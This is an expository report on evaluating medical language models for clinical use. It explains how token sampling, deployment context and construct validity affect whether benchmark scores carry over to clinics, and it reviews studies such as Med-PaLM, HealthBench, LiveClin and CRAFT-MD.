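# Evaluating Language Models for Clinical Use in the Setting Where They Will Be Used

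## Medical language models, their clinical uses and the tests they are given

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, and both patients and clinicians now ask them medical questions. To find out whether the answers are correct and safe, researchers usually test a model on its own, with exam questions or written cases. Evaluation for clinical use has the harder aim of learning how the model will perform with the users, patients and working conditions of the place that plans to use it.

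### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a model on very large collections of text, whose contents they often do not disclose. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Unreal!", which may split into "Un", "real" and "!". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

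The model usually picks each next word at random, with more probable words picked more often. This is the main reason the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose a user asks about a sore calf, and the answer so far ends with "This is most likely a". The model might give "strain" a probability of 70 percent, "clot" 20 percent and "cramp" 10 percent. One run in five would then discuss a blood clot and give different advice about seeing a doctor.

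A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favors the most likely tokens. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 those in the example become roughly 91, 7 and 2 percent. Another setting, Top-P, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. At 90 percent, "cramp" would drop out of the example.

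McKinney and colleagues recommend that testers hold these settings fixed and run each case several times. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question in 10 percent of runs, a tester who asks once will miss it 90 percent of the time. With five independent runs, the tester will miss it 59 percent of the time, and with twenty, 12 percent.

Besides chance, a model's answer can change because of the wording of the question, anything earlier in the same conversation, or an update by the developer. The primer recommends testing a locked version of the model and sending each question in a fresh session. These steps make a test repeatable, but they also remove conditions that ordinary users encounter, such as a long conversation before the question that matters or a recently updated model.

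### The model and the system around it

People rarely use a model by itself. A company or hospital builds it into a larger system, which determines what text the model receives. The system usually includes standing instructions that the user never sees. It may also include a search function that fetches guidelines or other documents and adds them to the model's input, a connection to the patient's records, and tools that let the software act in other programs. The interface determines what a user can type, upload or overlook.

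OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets US users connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, which by default asks permission before using them. ChatGPT can also keep memories from earlier health conversations. At the July launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could get a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same product name. If two people with poor kidney function ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a bad back, and only the first has connected a record that shows the kidney problem, the model receives different text for each. It could be expected to warn the first person about their kidneys without asking, but not the second.

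OpenAI cautions that a medication may stay on the connected list after the patient has stopped taking it. Testing the model without the connected record would show neither the benefit of the record nor the error that an outdated entry introduces, so scores for the model and for the product measure different things.

### Three uses

In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) sort medical uses into four levels by how much the software may do. At the lowest level, it explains things, such as what MRI is. At the second, it reorganises existing information, such as by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At the third, it makes recommendations, such as whether an MRI scan is appropriate for a given patient. At the highest, it assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a clinician to sign. They argue that each level also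 has the unsolved problems of the levels below it.

Autonomy is a useful way to sort these systems, but harm also depends a good deal on who reads the output and whether that person could notice a mistake. Three uses that differ in this respect recur throughout this report.

In the first, a member of the public asks for advice. The asker is often the patient, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that US users sent over 40 million messages a week about somebody else's healthcare in October 2026. No clinician checks the answer before the asker, or the person they are looking after, acts on it by waiting, taking a medicine or going to hospital.

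Many US adults now use AI chatbots for health questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51 percent of US adults use AI chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34 percent of the 3,488 adults in the same survey use them for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15 percent to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These are personal questions, well beyond the general explanations at the bottom of the autonomy scale. Health use falls with age, from 44 percent of adults under 30 to 17 percent of those 65 and over, so the people who ask chatbots about their health are not representative of clinic patients.

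KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found similar figures. In a poll that ended in early March, 32 percent of adults said they had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. A separate KFF (2026) poll in May put monthly use at 29 percent, up from about 17 percent two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with three in five adults using AI for "their health or healthcare" within three months, but that wording may have taken in questions about bills and insurance. Pew and KFF polled nationally representative samples and got similar results with different questions, so "about a third" is the safer estimate for the United States. The only worldwide figure is a company count from OpenAI, which said in July that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT a health question each week.

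When people ask a chatbot for health advice, a doctor could sometimes catch an error later. Of the people who used AI for physical health advice, 58 percent told KFF that they then followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42 percent of those who used it for mental health advice. In a Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users said that the advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Some people turn to a chatbot because a visit is hard to get. Among the users KFF surveyed, 19 percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18 percent the lack of a regular provider or an appointment.

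A follow-up visit is also a limited check, because the doctor may never hear the chatbot's answer. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 30 percent of physicians think most of their patients are probably using AI, while only 8 percent say that most of their patients disclose it. Patients may also consult a model many times. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients through four weeks of diaries and found that they returned to a model throughout an illness to understand medical terms, prepare for talking to clinicians, seek comfort and, in some cases, negotiate over a treatment decision. An early error could affect many of those later conversations.

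In the second use, a clinician asks for decision support, such as which diagnoses to consider, which test to order or what dose to give. The same clinician decides whether to act on the answer, and so is the main safeguard against errors. A physician who knows the subject may spot a wrong dose at once. One who asked because the subject was unfamiliar is less able to, and a busy one may not review the answer carefully. Pharmacists, nurses and colleagues sometimes provide a further check.

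In the American Medical Association's survey of January and February 2026, 72 percent of physicians reported using at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024. The headline figure of 81 percent also includes physicians who were unsure which applications their practice offers. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care, at 39 percent, three times the share in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17 percent. These figures are self-reported and cover AI in general, not only language models. Products are also being connected to patient records. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* describes a link to Epic, a widely used electronic record system, that lets authorised clinicians retrieve and summarise patient information.

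In the third use, a system writes into the patient record with little review. After a visit, the software drafts the note, the discharge instructions or the billing codes, often without anyone asking it a question. Whoever opens the record next, perhaps a specialist months later, acts on the text and may not know that software wrote it. The clinician who signs the draft could catch an error by reading it closely. After that, the error looks like any other entry, and only the patient or somebody who knows the patient can tell that it is wrong.

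Copying out a medication list requires little autonomy, but a wrong entry can last longer than a bad recommendation, which a clinician may reject immediately. In the American Medical Association survey, 30 percent of physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28 percent used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. Since 28 percent also used it to summarize charts, one system's mistake could become another system's input. These figures don't measure how closely physicians read the drafts. Developers are also extending what the software can do unaided. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents, which are programs that operate other software, for work across healthcare systems.

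A model's deployment context is the setting in which people use it. This covers who asks, which patients they ask about, what information they provide, who acts on the answer and what checks follow. A system's intended use is a written statement of the task, users, patients and setting the system is meant for.

### The tests

Physicians want evidence before they adopt these tools. In the American Medical Association survey, 88 percent rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity as important. The evidence comes from several kinds of test, and one invented case illustrates most of the vocabulary.

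A vignette is a short written patient case used as a test item. For example, a 62-year-old woman might write that her left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight two days ago, and ask what to do. The reference answer is the answer the test counts as correct. In this case, it might be that she needs assessment the same day because of a possible blood clot. A reference answer should come with a source, a date and a country, since guidance differs between places and changes over time. Reference answers also vary in quality. McKinney and colleagues note that some studies take them from diagnosis codes already in patients' charts, while others convene a panel of experts.

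A free-text reply rarely matches a reference answer word for word, so graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria. The grader may be a clinician or another language model. For the swollen calf, the rubric might award points for mentioning a clot, urging her to get assessed that day, and telling her to call an ambulance if she becomes short of breath. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers compare models. MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, is an early example.

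A counterfactual pair is two questions that differ in only one detail. The tester might send the calf message twice, with the woman mentioning that she is Black in one version and white in the other, and compare the advice. Because answers vary from run to run, one mismatch proves little, and the tester has to repeat both versions many times to see whether race changes the advice.

The remaining two methods do not use written cases. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people, clinicians or whole institutions to work with or without a model, and compare the results. In a silent run, a system processes live cases for a trial period, but nobody sees or acts on its output. This tests the system on the clinic's real patients and untidy records at little risk to the patients, but it cannot show how staff would respond to the output.

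### Race-based guidance

A language model may repeat race-based guidance that has been withdrawn or is in dispute, and this failure is the main example from here on. Race-based guidance is clinical advice, or a formula or threshold, that changes with a patient's race. For example, older equations for estimating kidney function from a blood test gave a higher result if the patient was Black, so two people of the same age and sex with identical blood tests could receive different estimates.

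A patient who reads such an estimate at home may be reassured and do nothing. A kidney specialist may recognise the old formula and discard the estimate. If a system files the number in the record, people who read it there will not see how it was produced. Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to adopt one of these systems, and the developer offers a high benchmark score. What must the test contain for that score to be evidence about the clinic?

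## Why a test score may not carry over to a clinic

A high benchmark score supports conclusions about a clinic's own patients only if the test's questions resemble the ones people will ask there and good answers lead people to good decisions. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1950s, because they also use tests to measure things that nobody can observe directly.

### Construct validity

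Psychologists use the word "construct" for the thing a test aims to measure, such as depression or intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s.

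Researchers can check the questionnaire's criterion validity by comparing its scores with an outside measure, such as a psychiatrist's diagnosis or later suicide attempts. They can also check its content validity, meaning whether the questions cover the whole condition. A 1982 study found that the questions fully covered six of the nine criteria in the diagnostic manual of the time, dealt only partly with sleep and eating, and left out agitation. High scores should also come from depression, but a patient whose cancer treatment has ruined her sleep and appetite might score high without being depressed.

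Psychologists once treated these as separate kinds of validity. In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that they are all evidence about whether a particular interpretation of the scores is justified. On this view, now standard, a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Passing the US medical licensing exam is reasonable evidence that a medical graduate can start to practise, partly because researchers have compared doctors' exam scores with their later careers. A person who can answer the questions has usually also learned to take a history and to notice when somebody looks ill. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for a language model, which may have learned the answers without those skills.

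*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. For example, according to *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), a model can solve some collections of medical image cases from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can read a scan.

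An exam can easily miss race-based guidance. A model could give outdated advice on every kidney question and still score 99 percent on an exam where ten of the thousand questions concern kidneys. If the exam's reference answers come from the old equation, the model would lose marks for using the new one. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Omar adds that accuracy benchmarks check whether a model gets the right answer, but not whether its answer for the same patient changes with race.

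### Exam scores compared with patient charts

Alaa and colleagues want researchers to validate a medical benchmark before using it to rank models. They tried this on MedQA, using records from a large academic medical centre. The correct answer to each exam question was a drug or a diagnosis, and for each question they found ten physicians' notes with that answer in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the matching cases. The first three columns below give their results in percent. The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming every question counts equally.

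| Model | Exam questions | Matching patient cases | Cases whose exam question it got right | Cases whose exam question it got wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

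Every model did worse on the patient cases than on the exam, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the patient cases, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues call the relationship between the two scores modest, but across these seven models the correlation is about −0.06, close to zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the patient cases, but leaving it out raises the correlation only to about 0.18. Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but they are enough to show that the model with the top exam score can be the wrong choice.

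For individual questions, exam answers predicted performance on the matching cases above better than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They observe that models were barely more accurate on cases whose exam question they had answered correctly than on all cases, with GPT-4 scoring 29 percent instead of 28. But the overall figure includes those same cases. A fairer comparison is with the cases whose exam question the model got wrong, and that difference is large for several models. PMY MedLlama, for example, scored 45 percent when it had answered the exam question correctly and roughly 9 percent when it had not. The exam seems to have been some guide to which facts a given model could use, but very little guide to which model was best.

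Part of the drop probably comes from the exam's format. MedQA is multiple choice, and all the models did worse as the number of options grew. The real notes also contained far more medical concepts than the exam questions, and many of those concepts were irrelevant to the decision. The matching may explain some of the drop too, since two patients whose plans mention the same drug can have little else in common.

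MedQA also focused more on diagnosis than on treatment, and newer collections have not entirely fixed this. MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks from Stanford, was meant to come closer to clinical work, but only two of its 31 datasets nominally concern treatment planning, according to *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026).

Developers replaced GPT-4 and Llama 3 long ago, so these figures are out of date, but reviewers still rely on them. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) cite this one experiment when they warn that a benchmark built around exam accuracy may rank models incorrectly.

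### The gap as a sum of assumptions

The chart experiment shows that scores can fail to carry over, but it does not separate the causes. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, propose a way to do so. They write R_B for a model's performance on the benchmark and R_D for its performance in deployment. The difference between the two is the gap, and they treat it as approximately a sum of contributions, one for each assumption built into the benchmark:

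R_D − R_B = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γₙ

If doctors wrote the benchmark's questions but patients will write their own, one Γ is the resulting change in performance. A value near zero means that the assumption holds or that breaking it barely affects performance.

Raman and colleagues then sort the assumptions by the data needed to check them. A task assumption is that the test's questions and conversations resemble those in the clinic. Formally, it is the assumption that the benchmark and the clinic produce the same distribution of questions and answers. A tester can check this by collecting conversations from the clinic and comparing them with the benchmark. Finding no difference in a small sample is weak evidence that the two match, though, and Raman and colleagues add that someone who knows the field still has to decide which features to compare.

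An outcome assumption is the belief that a good answer leads to a good decision or result. Many benchmarks assume that the user will do what the model recommends, and others assume that a convenient measure stands in for the result that matters. Checking these assumptions requires data on what people do or what happens to them, because transcripts can't show whether a patient went to hospital. Raman and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers thought well of notes written with a model's help but got no better at deciding which patients to test.

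Both task and outcome assumptions affect the kidney example. Suppose a model still uses the old equation and overestimates the kidney function of Black patients. A test question that states the patient's race and blood result would reveal the error. A patient who types "my creatinine is 1.5, is that bad?" may never mention race, so the error might not appear unless a connected record supplies the patient's race. This difference in the information given to the model falls under task assumptions, while outcome assumptions cover what the reader does next. A kidney specialist may discard an estimate that a patient would trust, so the same model can do worse than its score with patients and better than its score with specialists.

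### From 95 percent to 34

Raman and colleagues take as an example a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to interpret medical scenarios. They relax the benchmark's assumptions one at a time and record the percentage of correct diagnoses at each step.

| What the score measures | Correct diagnoses (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given a full case written by a doctor | 95 | |
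| Model alone, given a single message written by a patient | 83 | 12 |
| Model in a conversation of several turns | 64 | 19 |
| User's own answer after the conversation | 34 | 30 |

Task assumptions account for the two drops from 95 to 64 percent, a total of 31 points. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions. They conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, and that closing the other half requires studies of what people do.

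The figures at the two ends come from the experiment. Raman and colleagues produced the 83 and the 64 in their own later analysis, by switching to single messages from patients and then comparing single messages with longer conversations. The paper gives no sample size, grading method or margin of error for either figure, and refers readers to its code. The grading method could matter a good deal, because a model may mention five conditions over a long conversation, and it will score higher if one correct mention counts as success than if it must give a single diagnosis.

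The "patients" were also not ill. They were participants who received a written scenario and asked a model for help with it. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes the data as 1,800 conversations about ten scenarios, held with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Command R+. Someone retelling a written case probably leaves out different details than someone in pain. The 34 percent therefore also comes from a test, though one much closer to ordinary use, and these models could perform better or worse with sick people.

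Nobody measured the last 30 points directly; they are what remains of the 61-point gap after subtracting 12 and 19. In a blog post about the same work, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) attribute all 30 to whether patients follow what the model tells them, but subtraction can't establish that. Participants may have overlooked the right condition in a long reply, forgotten it, or disbelieved it. If Raman and colleagues graded the models more leniently than Bean and colleagues graded the participants, the remainder would include that difference too.

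The size of each contribution also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the analysis had started with the conversation, and that doctors chatting with the model had got correct diagnoses 90 percent of the time. The conversation would then account for 5 points instead of 19, and the patients' wording for 26 instead of 12. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the total for the task assumptions is 31 in either order.

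The finding that the gap splits equally between task and outcome assumptions partly reflects the order in which they are counted. The total for the two task assumptions is fixed only if both come before the user's decision. Participants were right 34 percent of the time, which is about 53 percent of the 64 percent that the models got right in conversation. If participants were right only when the model was, and would have kept the same share of its original 95 percent, counting the user's decision first would lower accuracy to about 50 percent. Outcome assumptions would then account for roughly 45 points of the gap and task assumptions for 16.

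One remedy is to average over all the orders. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this for a related problem, in which several features of a model's data change at once. They assign each change its Shapley value, its average contribution across every possible order. With the figures above, outcome assumptions would get about 37 points and task assumptions about 24. But a tester needs a result for every combination of assumptions, and each extra assumption doubles the number of combinations. Raman and colleagues offer their sum only as a rough guide to which assumption to test first, and say that numbers from one experiment may not generalise.

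The results depend even more on the choice of measure. The 61-point gap is for naming the condition. In the same experiment, the models working alone chose the right disposition, meaning the level of care the patient needs, 56 percent of the time, and participants using them did so 44 percent of the time. This gap is only 12 points, but the models alone were wrong so often that a clinic that mainly wanted to send people to the right place could have rejected them without running an experiment on users.

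These problems affect the sizes of the contributions but not the distinction between task and outcome assumptions. Fixing the task assumptions may take more than Raman and colleagues suggest, though. A tester can't just replay old conversations to a new model, because the model may ask things that the recorded patient never answered. Developers often have a second language model play the user instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when the conversation went wrong, which can change how often a system succeeds. A simulated patient with a swollen calf might mention her long flight in the first message, while a real one might not think of it until asked.

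### Whether benchmarks are evidence of readiness

In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on scores. They argue that scores mislead in both directions. Many models with top scores have failed at clinical tasks that seemed closely related, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. They would use benchmarks only to find candidate models, and would justify deployment with other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow a system as people use it.

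Raman and colleagues describe a study in which Hager and colleagues gave the records of real hospital patients to models that do well on licensing exams. The models' performance dropped by up to 15 percent. A related problem is that better models may not save clinicians more time. In *AI for Healthcare*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026) recalls that one of his students found in 2022 that medical scribes, which draft notes from consultations, cut report-writing time by 9 percent. A 2025 study of much better models found a saving of 9.5 percent for the best scribe it examined. The two studies differ in more than the model, but Reiter offers a plausible explanation for the similar savings: clinicians still have to check the draft, and checking doesn't necessarily take less time when the model makes fewer mistakes.

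A model with a modest test score can still help if it is good at the one task a clinic needs and its mistakes are easy to catch. For example, a program doesn't need to be able to pass a licensing exam to remind a nurse that two of a patient's medicines interact.

The position paper has circulated under two titles that make different claims. In one, benchmarks "cannot establish" readiness, which means that no score is enough by itself. The evidence so far supports this well. The version on the conference's site has "do not measure" in the title and adds that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about readiness. This would make a score poor evidence even when combined with other evidence, which is harder to defend because a clinic learned a good deal from, for example, a 56 percent score on disposition.

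The best defence of benchmarks is practical. They are cheap, every model gets the same questions, and anyone can repeat them. Alaa and colleagues criticise benchmarks but still expect them to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because studying clinical usefulness usually requires building the model into a health system, which most researchers can't do. A clinic also can't run a randomised trial for every release, because a trial can take many months and the developer may have replaced the model before it ends.

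The two sides largely agree in practice. Nigam Shah, a co-author of the position paper, also helped develop MedHELM, and in an interview with Stanford Medicine (2025) he stressed the need to evaluate models in the context where people use them. Reiter thinks that benchmarks can filter out really bad approaches but can't identify good ones. But if some models with modest scores do help patients, a clinic that considers only the top three on a leaderboard will miss them. It would do better to exclude models for specific dangerous failures, such as telling somebody with a probable blood clot to rest at home.

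There is also direct evidence that comparisons between models can carry over. In *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, Pollet and McDermott (2026) trained 12 algorithms to predict events from hospital records in two databases. For each database, they set ten tasks that experts considered clinically meaningful, such as predicting death or organ failure, and ten that a computer generated at random. A random task might be to predict whether an arbitrary code will appear in a patient's record within an arbitrary period.

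The rankings were surprisingly similar across the four settings. For any two settings, 76 to 92 percent of the comparisons between pairs of algorithms came out the same way, compared with about half expected by chance. The same algorithm came first in all four, and the same three came last. If meaningless tasks can identify the better algorithm, a benchmark may not have to resemble the clinic closely to help choose candidates.

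The two studies changed different things, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the reshuffled rankings on MedQA. Pollet and McDermott's algorithms always worked from the same kind of record and made the same kind of yes-or-no prediction. The models in the MedQA experiment went from short multiple-choice exam questions to long, untidy notes with no answer choices. Rankings probably carry over better when the form of the task stays the same, which is a reason to build tests from the kind of input a clinic uses. Pollet and McDermott also found that on individual clinical tasks, about one in six comparisons went against the overall ranking, and they say that meaningful tasks remain essential for decisions about deployment. Their algorithms were not chatbots, and no user acted on the predictions before they were scored.

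A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a clinic to use. The best of five models may still send too many people home, and the clinic needs an estimate of how often this happens with its own patients and staff before it can decide. A trial can provide that estimate for one version of a model. When the developer releases the next version, the clinic has to assume that the result still applies. Running the same benchmark on both versions is an inexpensive way to check whether the new one has become worse at something the trial depended on.

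## Tests of the model alone: exam questions, graded answers and scripted cases

Since 2022, tests of the model alone have come closer to clinical work by using patient records and simulated conversations as well as licensing exams. They now rely less on some of the task assumptions, but they still rely on the outcome assumptions because nobody in these tests acts on the model's answers.

### Med-PaLM and its 140 graded answers

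Google's Med-PaLM set the pattern for much of this work. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) first tested a model called Flan-PaLM on MedQA's licensing-style questions. It got 67.6 percent right, over 17 points more than the previous best. They then tuned Flan-PaLM on 40 example answers from clinicians to make Med-PaLM, so the exam score is for the earlier model.

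The 67.6 percent also came from a vote, in which the researchers had the model work through each question 11 times and took the most common answer. Without the vote, the model scored 60.3 percent, which is closer to what a user who asks once would get. Scores then rose quickly. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, cite 96 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, which left little room for the exam to show which of two good models is better.

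The more influential part of the Med-PaLM work was its grading of written answers. Singhal and colleagues had both models and a panel of clinicians answer 140 questions of the kind consumers ask, 100 of them common search-engine queries such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" Nine other clinicians in the US, the UK and India then graded the answers without knowing the source. Each answer had one grader, who judged it on 12 points, including agreement with scientific consensus, missing information and possible harm. The table gives the main results as percentages of answers.

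| Judgement by the grader | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Leaves out important information | 47 | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Inaccurate or inapplicable for some group of patients | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Graders judged Med-PaLM's answers about as safe as the clinicians', but found incorrect or inappropriate content in the model's answers about 13 times as often. Tuning had made such content slightly more common. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuned model wrote longer answers, which left out less but gave it more chances to be wrong. The graders evidently thought most of these errors were harmless, a judgement that depends on who they imagined reading the answer.

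The percentages come from only 140 questions. A harm rate of 5.9 percent is about eight answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 percent. The bias rates of 0.8 and 1.4 percent are about one answer and two, too few to show that the model was less biased than the clinicians. The questions were also unlikely to reveal bias. Asking how serious atrial fibrillation is, for example, gives a model no particular reason to mention race. Later researchers wrote adversarial questions, such as those in EquityMedQA, to test for bias.

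Singhal and colleagues wrote that their harm ratings were subjective estimates because the work "was not grounded in a specific intended use and sociocultural context". Their graders had to assume that either a consumer or a physician might act on the answer. The severity scale came from a system for reporting incidents in hospitals, where physicians disagree about the severity of an injury even when they know its circumstances. Singhal and colleagues called for evaluations tied to one or more specific clinical uses, and for tests that change a patient's demographic details where the answer should stay the same.

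The Med-PaLM paper also notes that a model trained on text from one period may repeat that period's medical consensus. It reports that this was rare in Med-PaLM's answers, but a model could repeat withdrawn race-based guidance for this reason, and 140 general questions would be unlikely to reveal it.

### Tests on patient records

In October 2024, Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 studies of language models in health care for JAMA and found that only 5 percent had used data from real patient care. Many of the others had tested medical knowledge with exam questions or invented cases.

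The 2024 study by Hager and colleagues showed what such tests could miss. It used 2,400 cases from patients with abdominal pain who had one of four common conditions, such as appendicitis. In one version of the test, a model began with the patient's history and had to request the physical examination, blood tests and scans it wanted. The models diagnosed less accurately than physicians, often ignored treatment guidelines and sometimes changed their diagnosis when the same information arrived in a different order. An exam question can't reveal this sensitivity to order because it presents the facts in one fixed order.

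All of the models were open ones from the Llama 2 generation, which developers have long since replaced, so the size of the shortfall is out of date. More recent work still finds a shortfall of the same kind. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MR-Bench, a benchmark built from hospital data, and reports a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on clinical decisions, even for advanced models.

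### Benchmarks that come closer to practice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics instead of an answer key. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the grading criteria. A language model grades each reply against the criteria, and each criterion the reply meets adds or subtracts points. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60 percent.

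A total score like this can hide whether a reply met the most important criterion. Suppose a rubric for the woman with the swollen calf gives 8 points for telling her to be assessed that day, 7 for mentioning a clot, 5 for telling her to call an ambulance if she becomes breathless and 5 for plain language. A reply that does everything except tell her to be assessed that day scores 17 out of 25, or 68 percent. A reply that only tells her, in plain language, to be assessed that day scores 13, or 52 percent, although it is probably the safer of the two. A clinic would need to see the results for each criterion.

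Grading with rubrics adds a second source of error because the grading model can misjudge a reply. Ren and colleagues warn that results can vary with the choice of grader. HealthBench's conversations are also mostly synthetic, and the model being tested writes only the next reply, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it would have asked the right question earlier.

MedHELM addresses the narrow choice of tasks. Its developers worked with clinicians to list 121 tasks that arise in medical work, including writing notes, explaining results to patients and scheduling, and then looked for datasets to match. The list shows where datasets are scarce, as in treatment planning, mentioned earlier. A clinic can look up its own task and ignore the overall ranking. But the patients and records in a dataset may differ from the clinic's even when the task is the same, and several of the datasets are older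 exam-style collections.

A fixed benchmark eventually leaks into the text that developers train on, and its reference answers go out of date as medicine changes. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws on case reports that journals published in the previous six months, and its developers plan to replace the whole set every January and July, at an estimated cost of $53,500 each time. The first edition has 1,407 cases, with questions checked by 239 physicians. Each case begins with what was known when the patient arrived and continues through three to six multiple-choice questions, adding new findings along the way.

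The best model got 35.7 percent of cases right. A case counts only if the model answers every question in it correctly. Cases average 4.7 questions, so a model that got 80 percent of individual questions right would score about 35 percent if its errors were independent. Senior physicians did better than all the models on a sample of 100 cases, but o3 and GPT-5 slightly outscored less senior specialists. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

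Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 scored up to 45 percent on cases published before its training data ended and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. They attribute the difference to leaked questions and outdated knowledge. Leaks inflate the score on older cases, while outdated knowledge lowers the score on newer ones, so the two problems call for different remedies. The comparison can't separate their effects.

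LiveClin's questions may favour o3, which wrote, criticised and screened them before physicians saw them, and then finished at or near the top. But o3 was a strong model and may have ranked that high anyway. Case reports also favour unusual patients, although Wang and colleagues found that most models' accuracy on rare conditions was within five points of their accuracy on common ones. More importantly, LiveClin does not test whether a model can seek out information, because each new finding is given with the next question.

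CRAFT-MD (Johri et al., 2025) tested how well language models interview patients and diagnose them. One language model played the patient, working from a written case, and the model under test interviewed it and made a diagnosis. GPT-4 was right 82 percent of the time when it read the full case and chose from a list of diagnoses. Its accuracy fell to 49 percent without the list, and to 26 percent when it also had to interview the simulated patient instead of reading the full case. It collected all the relevant history in only about 71 percent of the conversations. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment is still well designed because it changes one condition at a time. Its weakness is that simulated users are poor predictors of how real people behave.

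A 2026 comparison of models in Nature Medicine included 100 questions that clinicians had asked in practice, so nobody had to guess what a clinician would type. But 100 questions is a small sample for detecting a rare but dangerous failure. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of such questions, a sample of 100 will contain no example 37 percent of the time. Grading the answers also doesn't show what the clinicians would have done with them.

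### Whether exam scores predict other scores

If exam scores predicted performance on more realistic tasks, exams could replace more expensive tests. Kim and Yoon looked for this relationship in 168 published studies, which contained 702 results for 85 models. For each task, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on MedQA. The rank correlation averaged 0.59 across tasks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. MedQA correlated more strongly with performance on the tasks than any of the other 14 benchmarks they tested. Its average correlation with other medical benchmarks was higher, at 0.81.

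Kim and Yoon's correlation of 0.59 mainly measures how well one exam predicts another, though they describe it as a correlation with "real-world clinical performance". Most of their data came from other written tests, with clinical vignettes supplying 39 percent of the results, quizzes 23 percent and board examinations 16 percent. Two-thirds came from multiple-choice questions.

The breakdown by task is more useful to a clinic.

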